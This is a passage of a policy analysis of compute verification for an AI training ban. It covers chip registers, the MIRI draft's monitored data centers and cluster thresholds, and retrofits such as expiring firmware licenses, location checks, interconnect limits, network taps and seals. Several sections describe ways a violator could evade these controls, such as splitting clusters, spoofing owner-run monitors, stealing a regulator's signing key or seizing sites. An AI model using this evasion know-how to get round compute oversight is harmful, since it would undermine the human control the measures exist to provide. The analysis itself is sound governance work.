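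Access rules could limit the damage. Scher and colleagues would let international inspectors spot-check sales records without seeing all of them. Shavit suggests that companies worried about visitors could send the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, after removing the storage that might hold their data. Shavit's proposal also protects training records with hashes, short codes computed from a file that commit its owner to the contents without revealing them. A chip register could use the same method. An owner could file a hash of each entry, with random digits added so that nobody could guess the original, and reveal only the entries that inspectors picked. The owner could not change an entry afterwards without changing its hash. Inspectors would still need to know how many chips to expect, so the total would have to come from sales records.

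For accelerators, a register seems worth this loss of secrecy, because without one inspectors can't tell a missing chip from one they have never heard of. The case for registering gaming GPUs seems weaker. A complete register would put more than 100 million private computers on a government list, and most of their cards have too little memory to train a large model. Shavit calls policing people's personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and leaves them out. The MIRI draft avoids most of the problem by counting total speed. Nobody would have to declare anything until they had dozens of the fastest cards or hundreds of ordinary ones, which exempts practically every gamer. To find the few who own that many, officials could ask retailers and distributors to report only very large orders.

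## Moving chips into monitored data centers

A register shows where chips should be, but inspectors who visit a site twice a year cannot tell what its chips did between visits. The MIRI draft would therefore bring nearly all AI chips into a limited number of declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them continuously. It is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed that requires this. Article V lists the duties, and an appendix describes how governments would carry them out.

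### What Article V requires

The duties apply to covered clusters. A set of chips is a covered cluster if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s or if it has more accelerator memory than they do (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. Scher and colleagues list three examples of covered clusters, which are three servers with eight H100s each in one building, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and every supercomputer. Some supercomputers have never trained an AI model, and some belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at such sites.

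Each government has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find the covered clusters in its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It must also submit a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations, serial numbers and connections by then, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors must be able to enter the sites. The draft suggests, for example, that they be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body can tell it to merge some of them.

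After that, a government has to announce a transfer of chips 14 days in advance and get the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch. For a transfer between countries, both governments must also agree with the technical body on the route and on who has custody of the chips. Emergency transfers can go ahead before anyone reports them. The rule covers "any planned transfer of AI chips," which, taken literally, includes the sale of a single chip. Elsewhere the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, so negotiators would probably have to limit the approval rule to larger transfers. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction.

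Governments have declared and gathered weapons stockpiles before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they have declared 97 production facilities. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The treaty also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, which made the missiles easier to monitor. The MIRI draft would likewise keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible. Unlike the missiles, most AI chips belong to companies rather than governments, so each country would also need a domestic law that binds the owners.

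### Which chips would move

Most chips would stay where they are. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become monitored sites if they can be fitted with cameras, seals and other security equipment. If not, their chips would have to move elsewhere. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger facilities. The draft has no clear rule for sites between those sizes.

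Owners keep their chips in either case and can go on using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Those whose chips have moved would connect remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage owners to move their chips early by offering cheap electricity or buying the chips.

The receiving sites would need about 2.6 gigawatts of power if the 2.6 million H100-equivalents without a listed owner were all in clusters small enough to move. Data centers were already short of room at the end of 2025, when buyers had millions of chips they had not yet switched on. A training ban would free some capacity by idling chips that developers now use for large training runs. Scher and colleagues still expect that gathering chips could take longer than finding them, because governments might have to build more space. In the meantime, the draft requires owners to switch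 off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors check that they stay off.

### The timetable

The appendix sets deadlines by cluster size, starting with the largest clusters. The last column of the table shows how long the smallest cluster in each size range would take to exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring (H100-equivalents) | Main work at this stage | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
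|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | Officials go to the largest sites to stop anyone removing chips | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | Officials trace sales, interview builders and visit suspected sites | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | Clusters below 1,000 move to secured sites | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | Officials search for the remaining small clusters | 2 years |

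The deadlines closely match the training times, so a cluster at the bottom of its size range could not finish a banned run before monitoring begins, but larger clusters in the same range could. A cluster of 500 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, and the timetable allows until day 100 to find it. If it ran at a fifth of the assumed rate, as some real training runs have, it would take 117 days and would not finish before the deadline.

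The appendix's timetable also conflicts with Article V. It allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but Article V gives governments 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster. A government that kept to the timetable could be in breach of the agreement from day 121. The deadlines are consistent only if the 120 days apply to clusters that owners have reported and the two years apply to the search for the rest. The appendix supports this reading, since it requires owners to report all covered clusters from day 1. A final text would have to make this explicit, because otherwise either government could accuse the other of a violation over a few undiscovered servers.

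Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be monitored within days, even though most clusters would take much longer. They base this on a curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. There is little public data on small clusters, so the lower end of the curve is mostly extrapolated.

The notes to Article V mention a slower alternative that allows 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would help intelligence agencies that need time to expand their searches, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

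### Why the limit is 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to fit their limits on training. They consider it "somewhat impractical" for an owner of 16 H100s to spend two years breaking the ban. They also think training on this scale is probably safe, as long as the agreement restricts research into better algorithms too.

MIRI also wants the limit to exclude most household and personal use, and very few individuals own 16 H100s.

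A lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues already consider a limit of 16 challenging to enforce, but they say the technical body might have to lower it to 8. The head of that body could lower the limit immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

### The memory limit

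The original draft of November 2025 measured clusters only by speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the group added the memory limit the following April. With only a speed limit, someone could still train one model across many small sites, each below the limit. The draft already banned this, because it counted chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

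Each site usually has to hold a full copy of the model, so a site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. With 1,280 gigabytes, a site can train a model with at most 80 billion parameters by the common method. Some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than the H100, so under the old definition a small site could have held a far larger model. Developers can also divide a model among sites, as Pluralis-8B's developers did, but then the sites have to exchange data much more often.

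MIRI tested the change with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to training runs far larger than anyone has tried over the internet, so its exact figures are uncertain. In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a model on the scale of today's best and required five times as many sites. Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep it secret. MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept twice the cost. The larger number of sites is the better safeguard, because it gives inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose the network.

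In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer to use computing speed alone, arguing that memory speed and the bandwidth between chips vary too much to serve as a clear trigger. That objection applies less to the amount of memory, which is a fixed number on a chip's data sheet.

The new limit greatly reduces the number of chips that some owners could keep without declaring them.

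| Chip | Covered cluster starts at (speed only) | Covered cluster starts at (speed or memory) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 chips | 17 chips |
| H200 | 17 chips | 10 chips |
| RTX 5090 | 76 cards | 41 cards |
| RTX 4090 | 96 cards | 54 cards |
| RTX 5070 | 256 cards | 107 cards |

The figures for the RTX cards depend on whether graphics card memory counts, which MIRI has left unclear. Its explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have, but the definition in the draft refers to "accelerator memory," which could include the memory on a graphics card. Under the broader reading, three of Apple's largest Mac Studios, with 512 gigabytes each, could count as a covered cluster even though together they are much slower than one H100.

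### Cluster limits in other proposals

Two other proposals limit computing speed as well as the total FLOP of a training run. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments cap both the computation that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs.

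The table converts their limits to H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, the figures would be half as large. The limits for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column shows how long a cluster at each limit would take to reach the amount of training compute that the same proposal bans, assuming 8-bit precision and 50% utilization.

| Proposal | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Above the limit | Time to reach the proposal's training ban |
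|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Monitoring at a declared site | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | 101 | License required | 317 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | 10,100 | Ban | 3 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 | 1,010 | Reporting | 32 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 | 101,000 | Ban | 4 months |

The MIRI draft allows clusters of any size, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Aguirre's limits apply to how fast a model runs, not to the size of a data center, so an owner could have more than 101,000 H100s but could not use them all at full speed to run one model. Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's lower limit as a licensing threshold, although he proposes only reporting at that level.

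MIRI's cluster limit is the lowest of the three, but also the loosest relative to the training run it is supposed to prevent. An owner just below it could break MIRI's training ban in two years, while one just below the licensing limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three centuries. It would take that long because *A Narrow Path* allows training runs a thousand times larger. Its upper limit is also close to the size at which satellites can still find most data centers, so a banned cluster would be much easier to detect than 17 H100s.

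As hardware improves, fewer chips are needed to reach any of these limits. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that a fixed limit would eventually apply to very small clusters or even single GPUs. MIRI's limit already applies to one server with eight Nvidia B200s.

### Whether to exempt gaming GPUs

The MIRI draft defines AI chips as chips "designed primarily for AI computations." This may cover gaming GPUs even though they are designed for graphics, because the definition lists GPUs among its examples and allows for other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. It leaves the details to an annex that nobody has written. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that any large enough set of chips that can train or run AI models counts.

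Shavit's chip directory and the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten both exclude gaming GPUs, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that owners could use them to break an agreement.

The case for exempting consumer PCs is partly practical, because inspectors would learn little from visiting more than 100 million of them. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. An agreement that seemed to threaten people's PCs would also lose public support that it needs for its other provisions.

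The argument against exempting gaming cards is that a chip's training speed doesn't depend on its intended use. If the rules exempted everything sold as a gaming card, a company could legally fill a data center with them. Chinese workshops already rebuild RTX 4090s for servers, and manufacturers would have a reason to sell more powerful chips under a gaming label. American export rules avoid this problem by taking the speed of gaming chips into account too.

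Exempting small owners is therefore safer than exempting all gaming cards. It would protect nearly every gamer, since hardly anyone has 41 RTX 5090s at home, while the rules would still apply to a warehouse full of them. The rules could also apply to some harmless places, such as a game studio, a university computer lab, or an internet café with 107 gaming PCs, which could be a covered cluster under the memory limit if each PC had an RTX 5070. The technical body would need a simple way to clear such places without making them send their computers to a monitored data center.

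### Objections to the plan

Some critics think 16 H100s is too low. One reader of the proposal calculated that a cluster of that size would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which had not caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need 50 years to match those runs even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. That estimate assumes 16-bit precision, and 8-bit precision would cut it to 25 years. A tenfold gain is also a low assumption for such a long period. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cluster would need only about two years. 64 H100s could exceed MIRI's own training limit in six months, so the higher figure makes sense only if negotiators also allow much larger training runs.

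Others could argue that 16 is too high, because it allows an owner to break the ban in two years without declaring anything. Nobody knows how many chips are in groups this small. If they made up 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, there would be 12,500 groups of 16 H100s. Halving the limit to 8 would double the time each group needs but add many more owners to the search.

The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the limit would drop from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. If research restrictions slowed progress to 1.1× a year, it would still be about 6 H100s after a decade. A commenter on MIRI's training thresholds points out that if a dangerous model took only 10^20 FLOP to train, which one H100 could perform in about a day, no limit would be practical to enforce. The commenter concludes that an agreement should be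 designed so that it never depends on a limit that low.

Owners might also have time to split large clusters into exempt groups before the agreement starts, since negotiations would probably be public and could last for months. The draft forbids this, along with moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but the ban would take effect only when the agreement does.

Purchase records are a better defense, because they show how many chips a company bought even if it later spread them out. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that a government could easily track the purchases of a few technology giants, and that cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of computing power. A company that split 10,000 H100s into groups of 16 would need 625 sites and would still have to explain where the chips went. Purchase records are less useful when the government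 itself wants to hide chips, because it controls the domestic records. A rival would then have to rely on its own tracking from before the agreement.

Monitored sites would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that gathers computing power and tracks researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near. Private ownership and inspections by a rival government are more concrete protections, but other countries would have little say at first, because only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the agreement.

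A government could also seize the sites in its territory. With a data center of 100,000 H100s, it could break MIRI's training ban in less than three hours and reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Inspectors would notice a takeover, but other countries would have little time to respond. The draft requires a country that withdraws to give a year's notice and to give up or disable its covered clusters, but a government set on breaking the agreement would probably ignore these requirements. Scher and colleagues mention placing important sites in third countries as one alternative.

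Known sites are also easier to attack. An earlier version of the draft, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this as one of the advantages of gathering the chips, because they would be easier to destroy if a country kept violating the agreement. The November 2025 version says "disable" instead. Neither version requires sites to be far from cities.

The last objection is cost. The draft mentions the US government's power to take private property for public use as one possible legal basis for gathering chips, but the government must pay fair compensation when it uses this power. At 2025 prices of $22,000 to $30,000 per H100, buying the 2.6 million H100-equivalents without a listed owner would cost $57 billion to $78 billion. Moving them without buying them would be much cheaper. If each chip were out of use for two weeks and could otherwise have earned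 $2.35 an hour, the lost income would be about $790 per chip, or $2 billion in total. Transport and new buildings would add to the cost.

The training ban itself would probably cause the owners' largest loss, because chips bought for large training runs would be worth less wherever they were. The draft doesn't specify whether governments would have to compensate owners for that loss. If they did, they would also have to pay the owners of big data centers whose chips never have to move.

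## Adding controls to chips already sold

Retrofitted controls could help inspectors tell what the chips in a monitored data center are doing. They could also give owners an alternative to moving their chips, and many owners would rather accept a control than move them. Retrofits would not help inspectors find undeclared chips.

| Where the control sits | What it does | Which existing chips can take it | What the owner has to do |
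|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Proves the chip's location, or stops the chip when a license runs out | Those with certain security features, probably the H100 and later Nvidia chips | Install an update |
| Server | Limits the server's traffic, or shows whether anyone has opened it | Nearly all, with some work for each server design | Let inspectors fit and check the equipment |
| Network | Limits or records the data that passes between servers | All, since it doesn't depend on the chip | Let inspectors rewire the site |
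| Building | Watches people, equipment, power use and stray signals | All | Admit guards and sensors |

### Why firmware can't reach every chip

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Updating it is the cheapest kind of retrofit because nobody has to touch the hardware. But a secure chip accepts only firmware that carries its maker's digital signature, so a government can't update the firmware on Nvidia's chips without Nvidia's help.

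*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) lists the features a chip needs before a firmware update can control it. The chip must reject unsigned firmware, prevent a return to an older version, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all of these. If its sister models and the newer Blackwell chips do too, an update could reach about 11 million of the 17 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The rest are mostly chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and each company would have to write its own update. Google and Amazon own most of the chips they design, so their updates would mostly restrict their own chips.

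Owners can also refuse a firmware update that adds a licensing requirement, and their chips will keep running on the old firmware for as long as the hardware lasts. A chip sold with the requirement, by contrast, stops working if its owner refuses to renew the license. Governments could make the update compulsory, and manufacturers could deny support and new software to anyone who refuses it. These measures would put pressure on a cloud company with customers to serve, but they would have little effect on someone with a few hidden servers and a working copy of older software.

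Fear of backdoors gives rival governments another reason to refuse. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, the slowed-down chip it makes for China, had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied there was one, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They would be unlikely to let Nvidia install new firmware on the 1.5 million H20s already sold unless Chinese engineers could examine the code and perhaps hold a second signing key.

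### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × (round-trip time − time to sign) ÷ 2

If the reply takes one millisecond, not counting the time the chip takes to sign it, the chip is at most 100 kilometers from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because indirect cable routes and busy networks can also cause delays. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

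Nvidia announced software of this kind, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as combining signal delay with other server data. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia would offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips, which can prove their identity more securely, and was looking into options for older ones. The software was voluntary, and Nvidia said it could read data but not control the chips.

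On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It has not said when the requirement starts. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the tool's records support audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is about 1% of the Nvidia accelerators that Epoch AI had counted by October 2025.

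Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, which is mostly what export enforcement requires. To enforce a training limit, inspectors also need to know which building a chip is in and which other chips it is connected to.

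A chip that stops responding is worth investigating, but it may have broken. At the failure rates seen on the Delta and Titan supercomputers, between 400 and 5,000 of every 100,000 chips would stop responding each year because of hardware faults. Thirty-two missing H100s, enough to break the MIRI draft's training ban in a year, would not stand out among these failures until someone inspected the hardware.

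### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require location checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular audits at the buyer's site.

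Under that wording, the requirement would not apply in the United States, where most of the existing stock is. It would cover a chip already installed abroad only when the chip next changed hands or crossed a border. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

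The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill's tracking requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Rep. Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about this and had put nothing in writing. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

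The bill is not yet law. In July, supporters moved to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators had not published the final text by December 4, and both chambers still have to pass the defense bill.

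Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect.

### Licenses that run out

Petrie's design for licensing works without an internet connection:

1. A regulator signs a license for one particular chip, good for a set amount of use.
2. The owner loads the license into the chip, and the firmware checks the signature.
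3. The chip records in its secure memory that it has used this license, so the owner can't load it twice.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until the owner loads a new license.

A regulator would renew licenses only for owners who could account for their chips, so stolen or hidden chips would stop working when their licenses expired. Longer licenses would let them do more computation before then. The table assumes that someone diverts a group of H100s just after renewal and runs them at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization.

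| License length | H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP before it expires |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 |
| 30 days | 390 |
| 7 days | 1,700 |
| 1 day | 11,700 |

Monthly licenses would raise the number of H100s needed to break the MIRI draft's ban from 32 to about 390. They would also limit what a government could do with a monitored site it seized. With 100,000 H100s and fresh 30-day licenses, the government could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is hundreds of times the MIRI limit but only about a quarter of the threshold for a ban set at 10^27 FLOP.

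Petrie estimates that chips with the right features could support such licenses within a year. Without new hardware, the design remains open to physical attacks on the chip, but Petrie thinks these might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The difficulty of repeating attacks would protect a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which 32,000 H100s take a year to reach, much better than a limit that 32 H100s can break.

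Nvidia opposes anything that could switch off its customers' chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber argued that hackers or hostile governments would eventually gain control of any built-in way to disable chips. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that was designed to give the US government access and had security flaws. Reber had no objection to optional software that owners control, which is how Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence.

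Withholding a renewal of one of Petrie's licenses has much the same effect as a remote off switch, even though nobody can send the chip an order to stop. Reber's worry therefore applies to the regulator's signing key. A thief who copied the key could license any number of hidden chips. If the regulator lost the key or refused to use it, lawful data centers would shut down as their licenses expired. Longer licenses would give operators more time to recover but would also give a cheater more time to train a model. The regulator could split control of the key among several countries, but each might then be able to block renewals.

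### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to make consumer hardware worse at one unwanted task. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter meant to detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half without slowing games. The company also began selling a separate line of chips to miners.

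In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. By late that year it reported that nearly all the desktop cards it was shipping from that generation had the limiter. It never tried to slow down cards that people already owned, and the limiter didn't affect AMD's cards.

Miners soon recovered part of the lost speed, and by May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter was introduced, they had defeated it completely. Ethereum's total hash rate more than doubled over those 15 months, though the limiter may have slowed the growth. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, which removed the limiter's purpose.

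Limiting AI training on gaming GPUs would be harder. Nvidia built the limiter into new products, wrote all the software involved, and had to recognize only one well-known calculation. AI training relies on matrix multiplication, which modern games also use to sharpen their images, and many people lawfully train small models at home. A retrofit would also depend on more than 100 million owners installing it. Even if they all did and nobody defeated it, halving the training speed of 111 million RTX chips would leave them with the combined theoretical performance of about 2.5 million H100s. The limiter's history is less relevant to accelerators in guarded data centers, where inspectors could check whether a control was still in place.

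### Limits on the links between chips

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND propose a "fixed set," a small group of chips with fast links to each other and only slow links to anything else. The owner could use each group to run existing models but could not efficiently combine many groups to train a large one. The proposal is meant for new chips for export, but inspectors could impose similar limits on chips already sold by changing the network equipment.

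The limits rely on the gap between training and inference traffic, which is enormous for a large model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that each copy of DeepSeek-R1 in standard training has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes each way every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the combined traffic averages about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs running the same model for users produces at most about 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token.

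Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026, in a project that MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised. They rented two servers with two A100s each and installed a program that measured the traffic between them.

| Work on the two servers | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Almost none, with regular bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
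| Generating images | Up to 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the alarm at 1 megabyte per second. Both kinds of training triggered it, but none of the ordinary uses did. DiLoCo cut a training run's total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to detect. This was a fairly easy test for the alarm, because the servers exchanged full updates every 500 steps, whereas Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates 146-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that better methods may eventually stay below the limit.

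Loading a model also set off the alarm. If the limit were a hard cap instead of an alarm, moving a 70-billion-parameter model onto a server at 1 megabyte per second would take about 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare exceptions, or sending each model through a server controlled by inspectors, which could check that the model is permitted and then pass it on at full speed.

The test shows that the measurement is simple, but not that it is secure. The monitoring program ran on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable." A secure version would need equipment that the owner can't alter. In 2026, the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that enforces the limit in each server tray, using network cards with their own processors. Neither project has tested the limits on a production cluster with thousands of chips. The limits may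 also work poorly against reinforcement learning, in which machines spend most of their time running a model instead of exchanging updates.

The amount of training still possible under such limits depends mainly on the size of each group. A group of eight H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP alone. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as fast as about 180 H100s, would need about two months, so enforcing the MIRI draft this way would mean splitting racks that Nvidia sells as single machines. If negotiators allowed training runs up to 10^26 FLOP, the same rack would need 18 years to reach the threshold and could stay whole.

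Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training across groups by a factor of perhaps 100, and think few violators would accept that. But a site with 10,000 H100s slowed that much could still train as fast as 100 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. For a site that large, inspectors would need tighter limits or a second check.

### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could learn more from the content of the traffic than from its volume. MIRI's Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system built around network taps, devices that copy the data going into and out of a group of servers. Cankaya designed it for two governments that don't trust each other at all:

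1. The tap computes a hash of each piece of traffic.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data itself.
3. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a sealed-off computer system.
4. That system repeats the recorded work and compares the results. It then reports only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was training.

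To hide a forbidden job, an owner would have to leave it out of the records, which the taps should prevent, or record it as something else, which repeating the calculation should expose. Sampling makes these checks practical. If one recorded job in 1,000 broke the rules, about 2,300 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one, and Cankaya expects computers to check millions of jobs a day.

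A failed comparison could result from cheating, a software bug or a single corrupted bit. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but that cheaters could blame technical faults if governments excused every mismatch. Each side would have to know the normal error rate before relying on the system, and nobody has measured it on a working installation.

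Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 2025 prices, those limits are $2,200 to $3,000 and $220 to $300 per H100. Retrofitting 20 million H100s at those limits would cost between $4.4 billion and $60 billion. These are targets, since nobody has built the whole system, though Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built prototype taps.

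### Seals, enclosures and guards

Network controls work only if the owner can't add another cable or swap the monitoring device for a copy. A tamper-evident enclosure is a case around a server or device that shows if anyone has opened it, for example by a broken seal with a pattern that is hard to reproduce. Some designs also erase a secret key when the case opens, so the device inside can no longer prove its identity. Nuclear inspectors have used seals for decades on containers that stay closed for months at a time. Servers are harder to seal because technicians have to open them to replace failed parts, and someone would have to witness each repair.

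Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra layer but doubts that anyone will soon make one that a major government can't get past, so the plan relies on physical guarding. Inspectors would continuously watch who enters the data center and which machines they touch. They would also watch the outer perimeter and the wiring of the taps, and place sensors near the servers to detect suspicious radio or sound signals. They would open and examine some of the equipment at random.

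Cankaya also assumes that neither side can trust a chip the other side made, even after inspecting it, so several devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes and check each other. On this assumption, a license check inside an Nvidia chip would not satisfy China, and one inside a Huawei chip would not satisfy the United States. Controls outside the chip avoid this problem but need a guarded building, so they would suit the large sites that hold most of the stock far better than thousands of small ones.

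### How long retrofits would take

Published time estimates range from weeks to years, mainly because they describe different things.

| Source | What it would take to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Install a basic traffic monitor that the owner could falsify | A couple of person-weeks |
| Cankaya | Deploy network taps built from existing parts | Weeks or months (a target) |
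| Petrie | Add licenses to chips with suitable firmware | Within 1 year |
| MIRI | Retrofit chips that inspectors already track | 1 to 2 years |
| Aarne and colleagues | Develop mechanisms that can resist determined attackers | 2 to 5 years |

The longest estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. It considers controls that would withstand a well-funded government with the chip in its possession. MIRI, whose estimate is shorter, assumes that inspectors have already found the chips and can guard them, so the retrofit doesn't have to withstand as much. Any of the shorter estimates could be too optimistic, because the prototypes so far have run on only a few machines and nobody has tried to install a secure retrofit on a million chips.

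Owners would have a strong reason to retrofit their chips quickly, since the MIRI draft keeps unverified chips switched off. At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, leaving a chip idle for a year would cost its owner about $20,600, almost the price of another chip. A company with declared chips would probably accept a retrofit that cost a few hundred dollars and let it switch them back on, but an owner who had kept chips off the register would not face this loss.

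## Buying back, disabling and destroying chips

Retrofits could take months or years to develop, and some chips may never be able to take one. Governments that have found such chips can keep them switched off, remove parts the chips need to work, buy them or destroy them. The table compares these measures. Its times are rough judgments because nobody has tried any of the measures on a large scale.

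| Measure | Time to reverse | Cost | Permitted AI services lost | What remains if the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified power-off | Hours or days | About $24,000 a year per H100 in lost rent | All, while the chips are off | Every chip |
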